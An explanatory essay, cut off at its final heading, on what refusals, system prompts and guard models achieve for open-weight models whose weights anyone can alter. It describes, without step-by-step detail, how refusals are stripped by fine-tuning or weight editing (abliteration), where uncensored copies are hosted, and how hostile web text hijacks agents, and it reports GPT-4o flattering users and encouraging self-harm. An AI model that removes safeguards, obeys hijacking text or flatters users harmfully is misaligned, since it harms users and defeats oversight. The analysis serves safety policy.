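# What prompt-level safeguards accomplish for open-weight models whose filters can be removed

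## What are prompt-level safeguards, and who can remove them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Examples include language models such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, as well as some image generators. Developers usually train such models to decline harmful requests, and some publish filters to run alongside them. Measures like these are prompt-level safeguards, which limit what a model produces in response to prompts (the text or images that people send it) but don't stop anyone from changing the model. Someone who has the weights on their own computer can therefore remove the safeguards, while someone using the same model through an app generally can't.

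### Downloading a model and using a service

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven degrees to which a company can share a model. At the most closed, the company keeps the model entirely to itself. Next come models that outsiders can use only through a particular application, such as the image generator Midjourney, and then models that other companies' software can call through an API (a programming interface), such as Anthropic's Claude 4. At the fourth degree, which includes OpenAI's GPT-5, customers can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little more on their own examples, but they don't receive the weights. The fifth is open-weight release, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, and the last two add the training data and code. People often call every downloadable model "open source", but the report notes that most come without the data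 and code, and some, including Llama, carry restrictive licences.

A company that runs its model as a service can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access, according to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 essay by Thinking Machines, which has itself released two open-weight models. A provider can also change the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face could take the files down, and Bengio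 and colleagues think such removals hinder many casual malicious users, but the copies people have already saved would still work.

Model weights are useful only to someone with a machine that can run them, and hardware requirements vary widely. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. The Gemma 4 family, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, comes in five sizes for devices ranging from high-end phones to servers. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model needs a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

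### Where the safeguards sit

Some safeguards are part of a model's weights, and others are code or text around the weights. Users of a finished chatbot can easily miss this difference because they see only that a request has failed.

A trained refusal is a tendency to decline harmful requests, learned in training and stored in the model's weights. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples and feedback, partly by rewarding it for declining the requests on the developer's list. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one such method, deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to teach the models to refuse a wide range of content and to resist prompts meant to get around those refusals. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards of this kind as "baked into the model parameters". Because the refusals are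 part of the weights, there is no separate file a user could delete to remove them, and every fresh download includes them.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safeguards that limit a model's dangerous capabilities, for instance by leaving documents about biological weapons out of the training data, from those that teach it to refuse. OpenAI used both kinds with gpt-oss. Of the two, only refusal counts as a prompt-level safeguard. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, which gives people a reason to remove the refusal.

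A system prompt is a set of instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. For example, the deployer might instruct the model to answer only questions about the company's products or never to discuss self-harm methods. The prompt is plain text that the deployer can rewrite at any time, but how firmly it binds the model depends on training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system messages from the company hosting the model over messages from the app's developer, and the developer's messages over the user's. Each party can then set guardrails at its own level.

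Models do not always follow the ranking. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message forbade the model to say "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user's message tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI concludes that developers who rely on a system message to block misuse may get less protection with gpt-oss than OpenAI gets with o4-mini.

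An external filter is separate software that checks prompts before they reach the model or outputs before they reach the user. In image generators, it is usually called a safety checker. Simple filters look for forbidden words, but many current ones are guard models, which are AI models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on one such model, explains that a guard model checks prompts and responses against a written policy, so the deployer doesn't rely only on the main model's own training.

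An input guard checks requests before they reach the main model, but does not check the replies. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a guard that does. For each token of the reply (a word or a piece of one), it estimates the probability that the text has become unsafe, so the surrounding software can cut the reply off midway. This adds little computation, taking 0.37 milliseconds per token on a data-centre chip checking 64 replies at once. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, published guards that label text safe, unsafe or "controversial". The third label is there because apps differ in what they allow. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, ShieldGemma 2 can check user inputs, model outputs or both.

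All of these guards are separate downloads, and developers of open-weight models mostly let whoever deploys the model decide whether to run them. OpenAI warns that some businesses will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without safety filters and encourages developers to add suitable ones. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for an open-weight model from August 2026, strongly recommends deploying the model inside a larger system "with additional guardrails as required". Nobody can enforce such advice on a person who runs the model at home. Casper and colleagues write that external filters are valuable to release with a model but trivial for anyone with access to the model to disable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same assessment.

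### Adversarial prompts and tampering

The phrase "breaking the safeguards" is used loosely for two quite different ways of getting a blocked answer out of a model.

An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safeguards should block. The attacker might put the request in cipher, translate it into a language that was rare in the training data, or split it into harmless-looking pieces. The attacker is usually the user, but in agent hijacking the hostile text is in a web page or document that an AI agent reads for the user. Neither kind of attack changes the model, so other users still get the same refusals, and the attacker may have to start over if the developer fixes the vulnerability.

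Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while generating a reply) to remove safeguards or add abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the main forms. Someone can train the model further until it complies with requests it used to refuse, edit the weights directly to suppress refusals without further training, or interfere with the activations while the model runs. All of these take far fewer resources than building the model did. A change to the weights lasts, and the person who made it can share the result. An uncensored model is a published copy of an open-weight model whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed, so its users don't need to know how to tamper with a model themselves.

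(The word has a second meaning in the field. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues reserves "tampering" for secret interference with a system during its development, such as planting hidden code in it. Casper and colleagues use it for changes that users make after release, which is the sense that matters for safeguards on open weights.)

Adversarial prompts work on both open and closed models, but tampering is mostly a problem for open ones. Some tampering with closed models is possible through the fine-tuning services that companies sell for them, which several of the harmful fine-tuning experiments cited by Casper and colleagues used. The providers of these services can at least monitor their customers and cut off their access. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say that tampering is exclusively a problem for open models because users of a closed model cannot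 access its weights or internal states.

The boundary is also unclear in a few other cases. An attacker can find some adversarial prompts only by computing with a model's weights, so having the weights also helps a person write prompts. Casper and colleagues report, as do Dombrowski and colleagues, that fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. A developer who retrains a model on algebra lessons may therefore weaken its refusals without intending to or knowing it.

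### Three levels of access

Which safeguards a person can remove depends on how much of the system they control. Someone who can only send prompts controls the least. The app builder or host also controls the system prompt and the filters, and anyone who holds the weights controls even more.

| Level of access | Trained refusals | System prompt | External filters and guard models |
|---|---|---|---|
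| Can only send prompts | Cannot remove; an adversarial prompt may get past them | Cannot remove; may get the model to ignore it | Cannot remove; may slip something past them |
| Controls the system prompt and filters | Cannot remove; can add instructions that tighten or loosen the model's behaviour | Can remove | Can remove |
| Holds the weights | Can remove by tampering | Can remove | Can remove |

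The middle row describes what a company hosting an open-weight model can do while it leaves the model as the developer released it. Strictly, the company has the powers of the bottom row, because the files are on its servers and it could modify them. An app builder who is the host's customer can do no more than the middle row describes, and the host may run its own filters that the builder cannot change or remove.

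Suppose a company builds a homework helper for teenagers on Muse Glimmer. It rents access to a copy of the model that a hosting company already runs, writes a system prompt that limits the conversation to school subjects, and adds one guard model to check questions and another to check answers. A pupil asks how to make an explosive from household chemicals. The first guard may block the question. If it doesn't, the system prompt and the model's trained refusals both make the model more likely to refuse, and if it starts to answer anyway, the second guard may cut it off. The pupil might get an answer by rewording the question or claiming that it is for a chemistry project, but cannot switch off any of these layers.

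The company's engineer can remove the prompt-level safeguards. She might drop them because they block too many innocent chemistry questions, or delete the system prompt during a test and forget to restore it. Only the model's trained refusals would then apply to the pupil's question, and the engineer cannot remove those while she rents access to the host's copy. If she downloads the weights and runs them on a machine she rents, she moves up a level and can remove the refusals too, even if the hardware is identical.

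Suppose a hobbyist downloads Muse Glimmer to a laptop. The compressed text model is a file of about 17 gigabytes, and Meta measured about 50 tokens a second on a MacBook with Apple's M5 Max chip, which is fast enough for conversation. The homework company's system prompt and guards are not in that file, so the hobbyist doesn't have to disable them. The trained refusals are in the file, and if the hobbyist enters the pupil's question without changing anything, they are the only safeguard that can prevent an answer. A hobbyist who is refused can give up, try an adversarial prompt, tamper with the weights, or look for an uncensored copy that someone else has made, and neither Meta nor any host can tell which.

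## Why might they seem pointless on an open-weight model?

If anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, a developer might reasonably wonder why it should spend money on improving them. The argument against doing so is a weakest-link objection, on which a safeguard is only as good as its resistance to the person best able to remove it. The argument has the following premises.

1. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is cheap.
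2. One person has to do it only once, because everyone else can download the result.
3. Nobody can undo the release of a model, or of a stripped copy.
4. The people who would do the most harm with a model are the ones who will strip it or find a stripped copy.
5. So making the model better at refusing harmful prompts prevents no harm worth counting.

In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) comes close to accepting all four premises. Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, calls a technology "insecure by construction" if a determined person can remove its protections over a weekend. But he doesn't draw their conclusion. He favours open release and wants developers to build refusals that nobody can remove without ruining the model.

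### What removal costs

The best-known figure for the cost of removing a model's refusals dates from 2023, when Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 on computing to retrain Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Hadley reports that refusals fell to roughly one percent. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, describes another early experiment, which retrained a Llama 2 model with about 100 hand-picked examples and an hour on a consumer graphics card. The model then complied with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously rejected.

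These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because removing refusals has become cheaper and requires less skill. Both experiments required someone who could assemble training examples and run a training job. Since 2024, people have also been able to edit refusals out of the weights without any retraining, a technique known as abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that the technique needs only one graphics card and that fully automated tools for it are publicly available.

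Newer models don't reliably resist having their refusals removed. Young took five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, edited them all with the same methods and the same nominal search effort, and counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each one still refused. After the established kind of edit, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below its predecessor's to 37 points above. After a more recent kind, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Young capped the search at 100 trials per model, so his results don't show what a longer search would achieve.

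Removing the filters from a very large model costs more, but not much more. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the price at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A criminal group could easily afford that. Vonk was commenting on tests by Anthropic, in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, managed 56.

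The premise that removal is cheap is therefore strong, though the quoted prices cover only the computing. Someone still has to run the stripped model, and the largest ones don't fit on a home computer. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 terabytes. That is about 90 times the size of the Muse Glimmer file on the hobbyist's laptop. Hadley dismisses size as "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone with enough hardware could host a stripped copy and sell accounts. He is right that the barrier could fall quickly, but until someone sets up such a service, it keeps out people who want to use a stripped model and lack the hardware to run it.

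In choosing research problems, Casper and colleagues count a safeguard as having "distinct implications" for open-weight models only if developers can apply it to an open release and users can't trivially disable it. Output filters fail the second condition, and closed models use them too. Ordinary safety training is also excluded, while methods such as curating the training data and training models to resist tampering remain. They warn that even a model that withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may be broken by an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars.

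Casper and colleagues say that the measures they leave off this list may still be crucial for managing the risks of open models, so the list doesn't show that refusals and filters are useless on them. They chose problems that need research specific to open weights. A safeguard that works the same way on open and closed models can fail that criterion and still be worth having.

### What the refusals were holding back

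The ease of removing safeguards would matter less if stripped models could give little dangerous help. Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much such models can give. They define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capabilities between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

They estimated those capabilities by multiplying the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark by the share of harmful requests it complied with. The benchmark covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and serves as a proxy for knowledge useful to weapon-makers and hackers. They scored whichever answer letter the model gave the highest probability, so a model inclined to refuse still got credit for what it knew. They measured compliance on 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A model scores near zero if it always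 refuses or if it knows nothing about these subjects.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They stripped out the models' refusals in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and by editing the weights. The table gives the biology results for Llama 3 with fine-tuning. The gap in the last column is the product of the two numbers after stripping minus their product before, calculated from the rounded results.

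| Llama 3 model | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance after stripping | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

Accuracy hardly changed once the models stopped refusing, which means Meta's safety training had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The gap between the original and modified models roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. It dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with nearly a fifth of the requests before it was modified. Editing the weights was even more effective, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance from 0% to 98%. Its answers to harmless trivia questions stayed about as good as before,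 while fine-tuning typically made them 10 to 30 points worse.

The gap grows with model size in the Qwen family too, partly because bigger models know more but largely because they refuse more before the edit. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the biology requests as released, so there was little refusal to remove. The largest complied with 21% as released and 98% after the edit.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that tests of the guarded version alone understate the risk of releasing a model. That seems right and supports the objection. But the gap between the guarded and stripped versions also measures how much the refusals withhold from a person who types a harmful question into an untouched copy. For the 405-billion-parameter model, they withhold nearly everything it could have supplied. Whether a wide gap is mostly a danger or mostly a protection depends on how many people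 strip the model and who they are.

The multiple-choice questions are a rough measure, because they are themselves harmless and a model may do well on them yet be poor at helping with an actual weapon. The study also covers only two model families, which had ordinary safety training and nothing designed to resist tampering. One side result is still worrying. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 50 harmless examples, taken from a dataset in which many examples showed a refusal, raised its compliance with the biology requests from 0% to 74%. A developer who accidentally weakens a model this way may then put it online for others to use.

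### Copies that nobody can recall

Hadley says that copies of models with their safeguards removed circulate as freely as the originals and on the same public sites. His team tested two of these copies on requests for help with terrorism, and one complied with 89% of them and the other with 100%. Few people need to remove the safeguards themselves, since Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers account for over 60% of downloads of models with weakened or removed safeguards.

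So the premise that one person's work serves everyone is strong if "everyone" means people who know that uncensored copies exist, look for one and can run it. People who only use hosted services had much less choice, at least in October 2025. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives access to models hosted by many companies.

Few people dispute that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that removing a model's safeguards is far cheaper when its weights are public than through a closed model's fine-tuning service.

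Irreversibility is a reason to take more care over refusals before release, rather than to neglect them. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that users will adopt its updates. Unmodified copies will keep refusing whatever the model refused on the day of release, perhaps for years, inside apps whose builders never download a newer version. The developer therefore has one good chance to get the refusals right.

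### Who does the harm?

The objection rests mainly on the premise that the most harmful people are also the ones who will remove the safeguards. That premise is plausible, but it has the least evidence of any of the objection's premises.

Bengio and colleagues write that many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. Both claims can be true, because some people who intend harm have little willingness to spend an evening setting up software.

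Direct evidence is hard to get because a model running on someone's own computer doesn't send usage data to anyone. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, describes the evidence about altered models as anecdotal. Several X users said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building. If the claim is true, at least one person with violent aims has sought out a stripped model, but it doesn't show how many others asked an ordinary chatbot.

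Hadley's own evidence supports both sides. His organisation has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack, and it links these cases to more than 70 deaths. At least 11 tools were involved, but that count doesn't show how many of the plotters had a model without safeguards. Hadley worries most about people who radicalise themselves online, for whom many small nudges from a chatbot may add up over time. A person drifting that way might never look for a model without safeguards, and might just keep talking to the one already on their phone.

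Hadley counters that a stripped model on private hardware is close to ideal for terrorists, who tend to prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. It requires no account, no company can see how it is used, and it can't be withdrawn. He takes the point about terrorists' preferences from Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who used it to argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient rather than transforming what they do. I don't think the preference for simple tools settles the matter in Hadley's favor, since an ordinary app is simpler than a stripped model.

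Some harms also come from people who never control the model. An attacker who hijacks an agent has to get past whatever safeguards the victim has left in place. Someone in distress who asks a chatbot about ways to hurt themselves is both the user and the person at risk. A skilled stranger's ability to remove the safeguards from another copy doesn't affect the hijacking victim or the person in distress.

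### Counting the harm

Even if the worst offenders do all remove the safeguards, it doesn't follow that the safeguards prevent nothing. That depends on how much harm everyone else would do, which a simple model makes explicit. Divide the people seeking harmful output into groups. For each group, multiply the number of people (N) by the chance that one of them gets the output (p) and by the average harm that results from a success (s), then add up the groups:

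expected harm = Σ (N × p × s)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people want harmful output from a model. Of these, 9,500 are casual users, who use the model unmodified and make little effort to get around a refusal. The other 500 are determined users, who will put in time, money or skill. Without safeguards, they all succeed. With safeguards, 80% of the casual users fail, but every determined user still succeeds. Each determined user who succeeds does 100 times as much harm as a casual user who does.

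| | Casual users | Determined users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People seeking harmful output | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Successes without safeguards | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Successes with safeguards | 1,900 | 500 | 2,400 |
| Harm per success | 1 | 100 | |
| Harm without safeguards | 9,500 | 50,000 | 59,500 |
| Harm with safeguards | 1,900 | 50,000 | 51,900 |

Successful harmful attempts fall by 76%, but harm falls by only about 13%. A developer and a critic could therefore describe the same model differently, depending on which figure they use.

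Casual users account for only 16% of the harm, so safeguards that stop 80% of that cut the total by about 13%. This result depends heavily on how much more harm a determined user does than a casual one. If a determined user does 10 times as much, the safeguards cut total harm by 52%. If the ratio is 1,000, they cut it by 1.5%, and the objection that they are pointless is nearly right.

The estimate depends just as much on the assumption that the safeguards stop none of the determined users. If the effort of stripping a model, or of running a stripped one, made one in ten of them give up, that would be only 50 people, but the reduction in harm would rise from 13% to 21%. If instead a quarter of the casual users who meet a refusal found an uncensored copy, the reduction would shrink to just under 10%.

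Real evidence could replace each of the invented numbers, though some would be easier to replace than others. To estimate the size of the groups, one would want to know how many people use a model through apps, how many run it themselves, and how downloads of uncensored copies compare with downloads of the originals. Downloads are an imperfect measure of how many people use a model because, as Sokhansanj notes, one user may download the same model several times.

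Casual users' chance of success depends on how often unmodified models comply with plain requests and adversarial prompts, and on what people do after a refusal. For determined users, tests like Young's measure how much refusal remains after someone tries to remove it. But a model that has stopped refusing may still give poor answers. Young cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

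Severity is the hardest to estimate. Incident records help, as do comparisons with what a person could have found anyway. Hadley's team graded models' answers against what a competent searcher would collect from public sources in a similar time. Developers can also estimate the worst case by making a model as dangerous as they can before releasing it. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for maximum capability in biology and cybersecurity, and it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level for biological risk. That result gives a rough upper limit on the harm from gpt-oss with its safeguards removed. It doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, which came out a year later and can build working exploits.

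## Who can reach an open-weight model only by prompting it?

Pupils who use a homework helper built on Muse Glimmer can only send it prompts, and they probably can't tell which model it runs on. If it refuses a request, they have the same choices as they would if a closed chatbot had refused.

The deployment-surface argument generalises from this case. A model's deployment surface is everywhere people or other programs can reach it, including apps, hosted services, agents and local copies. The weakest-link objection is mainly about local copies, where the user can remove the model's filters. If most people use the model elsewhere, then for them it is as closed as a proprietary model, and its refusals matter about as much.

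The comparison is right about what users can change, but it overlooks other differences. Unlike the provider of a closed model, the developer of an open-weight model can't see how it is used on other companies' servers, and those companies may not be monitoring for misuse. An attacker can also download the same model and test prompts privately, where nobody notices the failed attempts, before trying them on the app.

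Several companies can stand between the model's developer and the user. An app builder may pay a router such as OpenRouter to forward each prompt to one of several hosts, and that host runs the weights the developer published. Any of these companies could add a filter, but each could assume that another already has.

### How much use goes through hosts?

OpenRouter's records give an unusually detailed view of hosted use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Open-weight models averaged about 27% of the tokens in the year to November 2025 and had reached roughly a third by the end of that period.

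About 52% of those open-weight tokens were used for roleplay, meaning interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters. Programming came next, at 15–20%. Aubakirova and colleagues think open models appeal to roleplayers partly because content filters constrain them less, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the prompts or replies. An automatic classifier assigned the categories from the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to share data for a discount. One version of the study counts adult content as roleplay and the web version lists it separately, so it is unclear how much of the 52% is sexual.

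The study measures use in tokens, so one coding agent running for an afternoon can account for more of it than many people asking for advice. Programming requests routinely contain more than 20,000 input tokens, while the average for all requests is about 6,000. The study also leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own machine. Small models lost share on OpenRouter during 2025, but Aubakirova and colleagues note that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so their total use may have grown.

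By mid-2026 open-weight models were processing most of the tokens on services like this. In June the investor Tunguz put their share at 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that were labelled open or closed. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in August they processed 56% of tokens on AI Gateway, a similar service from the cloud company Vercel. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December 2026 don't label models as open or closed. The only Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top ten, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, together processed 17 trillion of the top ten's 147 trillion tokens, while one DeepSeek model processed 78 trillion.

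Even OpenRouter handles only part of the traffic. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that it processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or 30 trillion a day, including those from closed models. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day from models its customers have customised, according to Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). Its competitor Together AI claims more than 400 trillion a month, up from about 30 billion nine months earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

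These are companies' own figures, and they are not fully consistent. Lambert treats the 40 trillion as only part of Fireworks's business and expects the total to be well above 100 trillion. But according to Constellation Research, Fireworks also says that customised models make up more than 95% of its traffic, which would put the total closer to 42 trillion. Lambert calls measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

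Surveys give a different view because they count developers. In a survey of more than 950 developers that Mozilla published in July 2026, 79% used open models. Of those users, 51% had put one into a product or process in real use, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, found that developers commonly had difficulty with deployment, maintenance and infrastructure costs, all of which a hosted service handles for them. Constellation Research likewise expects businesses to adopt open weights faster than they start running models themselves.

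None of these figures compares hosted with local use. A host's token count excludes models run on private computers, and download counts don't settle the question, because one download may supply a service with a million users or a single laptop. Hosted use of open-weight models is certainly enormous, and most people who use these models probably do so through a host, but this hasn't been established. It is most likely to be true of the largest models, since few people own a machine that could run Kimi K3. For a model the size of Muse Glimmer, home use could be a much larger share.

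### What hosts add and leave out

A host that runs a model unchanged automatically passes on the model's trained refusals. Any further protection depends on the host and the app builder, and outsiders can seldom tell whether they have added any.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's performance depends on who hosts it. The study used request logs and tests from the last three months of 2025, taken from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to 29 hosts. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping. Hosts mostly charged within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models, but they differed widely in speed, in how much text a model could take in at once, and in how they reported errors. Some hosts were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests and others on nearly 5%. Some failed requests returned an empty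 reply with a success code, so an app receiving one can't distinguish text blocked by a filter from a server failure.

Li and colleagues warn that a host may compress or fine-tune a model, rewrite prompts or add safety layers, all under the same model name, though they didn't measure safety filters. Since hosts differ so much in things that customers notice at once, it would be surprising if they all filtered alike, and a safety test on one host may not hold for another. Improvements to a model's refusals may also take a long time to reach an app's users, because old versions stay in use. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, was still getting traffic after Alibaba released newer models.

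The customised models on Fireworks are a bigger problem for the deployment-surface argument. Their users can only send prompts, but the model they reach is no longer the one its developer tested. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals. A bank that trains a model on its own loan documents might therefore give its customers an assistant that refuses fewer harmful requests, and would discover this only by testing the new version.

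In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI advises deployers to add safeguards and not to show users the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer, without first filtering or summarising it. That text may contain language that breaks OpenAI's own safety policies. OpenAI deliberately did not train the models to keep it presentable, because people can use it to spot misbehaviour. OpenAI also says deployers can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. Deployers can follow this advice only if they read the card and have time to act on it.

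Deployers can filter prompts and replies with one of several free guard models. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, labels a prompt or reply safe or unsafe and names the type of hazard, such as violent crime or self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, reasons about whether text breaks a policy written by the deployer, who can change the rules without retraining the model. The reasoning makes it slow and expensive to run for a filter, and even its smaller version is as large as the smaller gpt-oss model. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is lighter, at 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and one variant checks a reply while the main model is still writing it.

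A two-person company that wants to add an assistant to its gardening app could rent access to an open-weight model, write a system prompt about plants and have a working assistant by the end of the afternoon. The model's trained refusals would be included at no extra cost. A guard would be a second model to rent, and it would have to run twice per exchange to check both questions and answers. Replies would take a little longer, and the guard would occasionally block a customer who only wanted to know which berries are poisonous. The company would notice all of these drawbacks but would rarely notice the benefit.

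A small app's developer also chose a host to avoid the kind of upkeep that SlashData describes, so they are unlikely to add a guard, which would be a second system to maintain, voluntarily. It is unclear how many small apps run a guard, but in those that don't, only the system prompt and the model's trained refusals limit the answers, unless the host filters them too. A system prompt about plants won't do much to stop a determined user from getting answers about pesticides.

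The same company may later let the assistant browse the web and order seeds. Hostile text on a web page could then hijack the assistant. Asking the customer to approve each action is a weak defence, since Mozilla reports that users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time.

### Hosts that sell models without refusals

The hosts and app builders discussed so far are willing to leave the model's refusals in place, but some companies have a commercial reason to remove them. An app that sells dark stories, for example, can lose customers when its model refuses to write a murder. Aubakirova and colleagues report that roleplay on OpenRouter shifted toward open models during 2025, with closed models' share of tokens falling from about 70% in May to 42% late in the year. Better or cheaper open models may explain some of that shift, and much of the roleplay is probably harmless fiction.

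*Uncensored AI in the Wild* could fairly describe cloud hosting of uncensored models as rare in October 2025, when OpenRouter listed only one. Such models are now easy to rent. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes Venice, a company that sells access to 144 text, image, video and audio models. These include mainstream closed models such as GPT-5.4 and several that Venice sells as uncensored. Venice commissioned one of the uncensored models from the creator of Dolphin, a popular uncensored model family, who built it from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Venice reports a 2.2% refusal rate for this model.

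Access to an uncensored model is cheap. Venice Uncensored 1.1 costs $0.20 per million input tokens, so a thousand prompts at OpenRouter's average length of about 6,000 tokens would cost $1.20, plus the charge for the replies. Venice also offers GLM 4.7 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, in a version whose refusals someone removed with an automated tool. Hadley warned that anyone with the hardware could host a stripped model and sell accounts, and this kind of business already exists, at least for models of modest size.

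Users' inability to modify a model protects nobody if the host has already modified it. Venice's customers, like the pupils using the homework helper, can only send prompts, but they don't need access to the weights because the company has already chosen a model that hardly ever refuses.

Other people reach uncensored models through small apps. 10a Labs found 1,643 public GitHub repositories for applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 110 mention Telegram, where a bot lets people with no technical skill chat with the model. A group of 77 repositories, which may overlap with the Telegram group, connect to Venice's service or use the model it commissioned. They include at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot notorious for its use in cybercrime. These numbers are rough, since an AI model classified the repositories without a human check, and an app with code on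 GitHub may not be running. They also don't measure how many people use Venice or the bots, which we would need to know to judge how much uncensored hosting weakens the argument.

### Which services does the argument cover?

The deployment-surface argument holds only if users can do nothing but send prompts, and the company running the model wants its refusals and checks that its own changes haven't damaged them. Most shops, banks, schools and search services do want the refusals. A shop, for example, gains nothing from an assistant that explains how to make explosives and could be badly embarrassed by one. The argument is strongest when such a company runs the model as released, because its users are then in much the same position as users of a closed model, and better refusals protect them directly. This applies to attempts to hijack the company's agents as well as to customers' own questions.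 If the company has customised the model, the argument depends on whether it tested the customised version.

Roleplay services are harder to classify. An operator may want violent or sexual fiction but still want the model to refuse to write sexual content about children or encourage suicide. If the model refuses all of it, the operator may switch to an uncensored one and lose the refusals that everyone wanted to keep. A developer that wants these services to keep its safeguards therefore has a reason to make them narrower as well as harder to bypass.

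The argument only partly holds for people who rent raw access from a host and so control the system prompt but not the weights. The model's trained refusals may stop someone testing an idea on impulse, but a determined person with a few dollars can open an account at Venice instead.

The argument fails for Venice's uncensored products and for anyone running their own copy at home. Some home users leave the server that runs their model, often a program called Ollama, open to the internet. A stranger who finds such a server can usually do little more than send prompts, but whether the model refuses depends on which version the owner downloaded.

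## How well do open-weight models resist hostile prompts?

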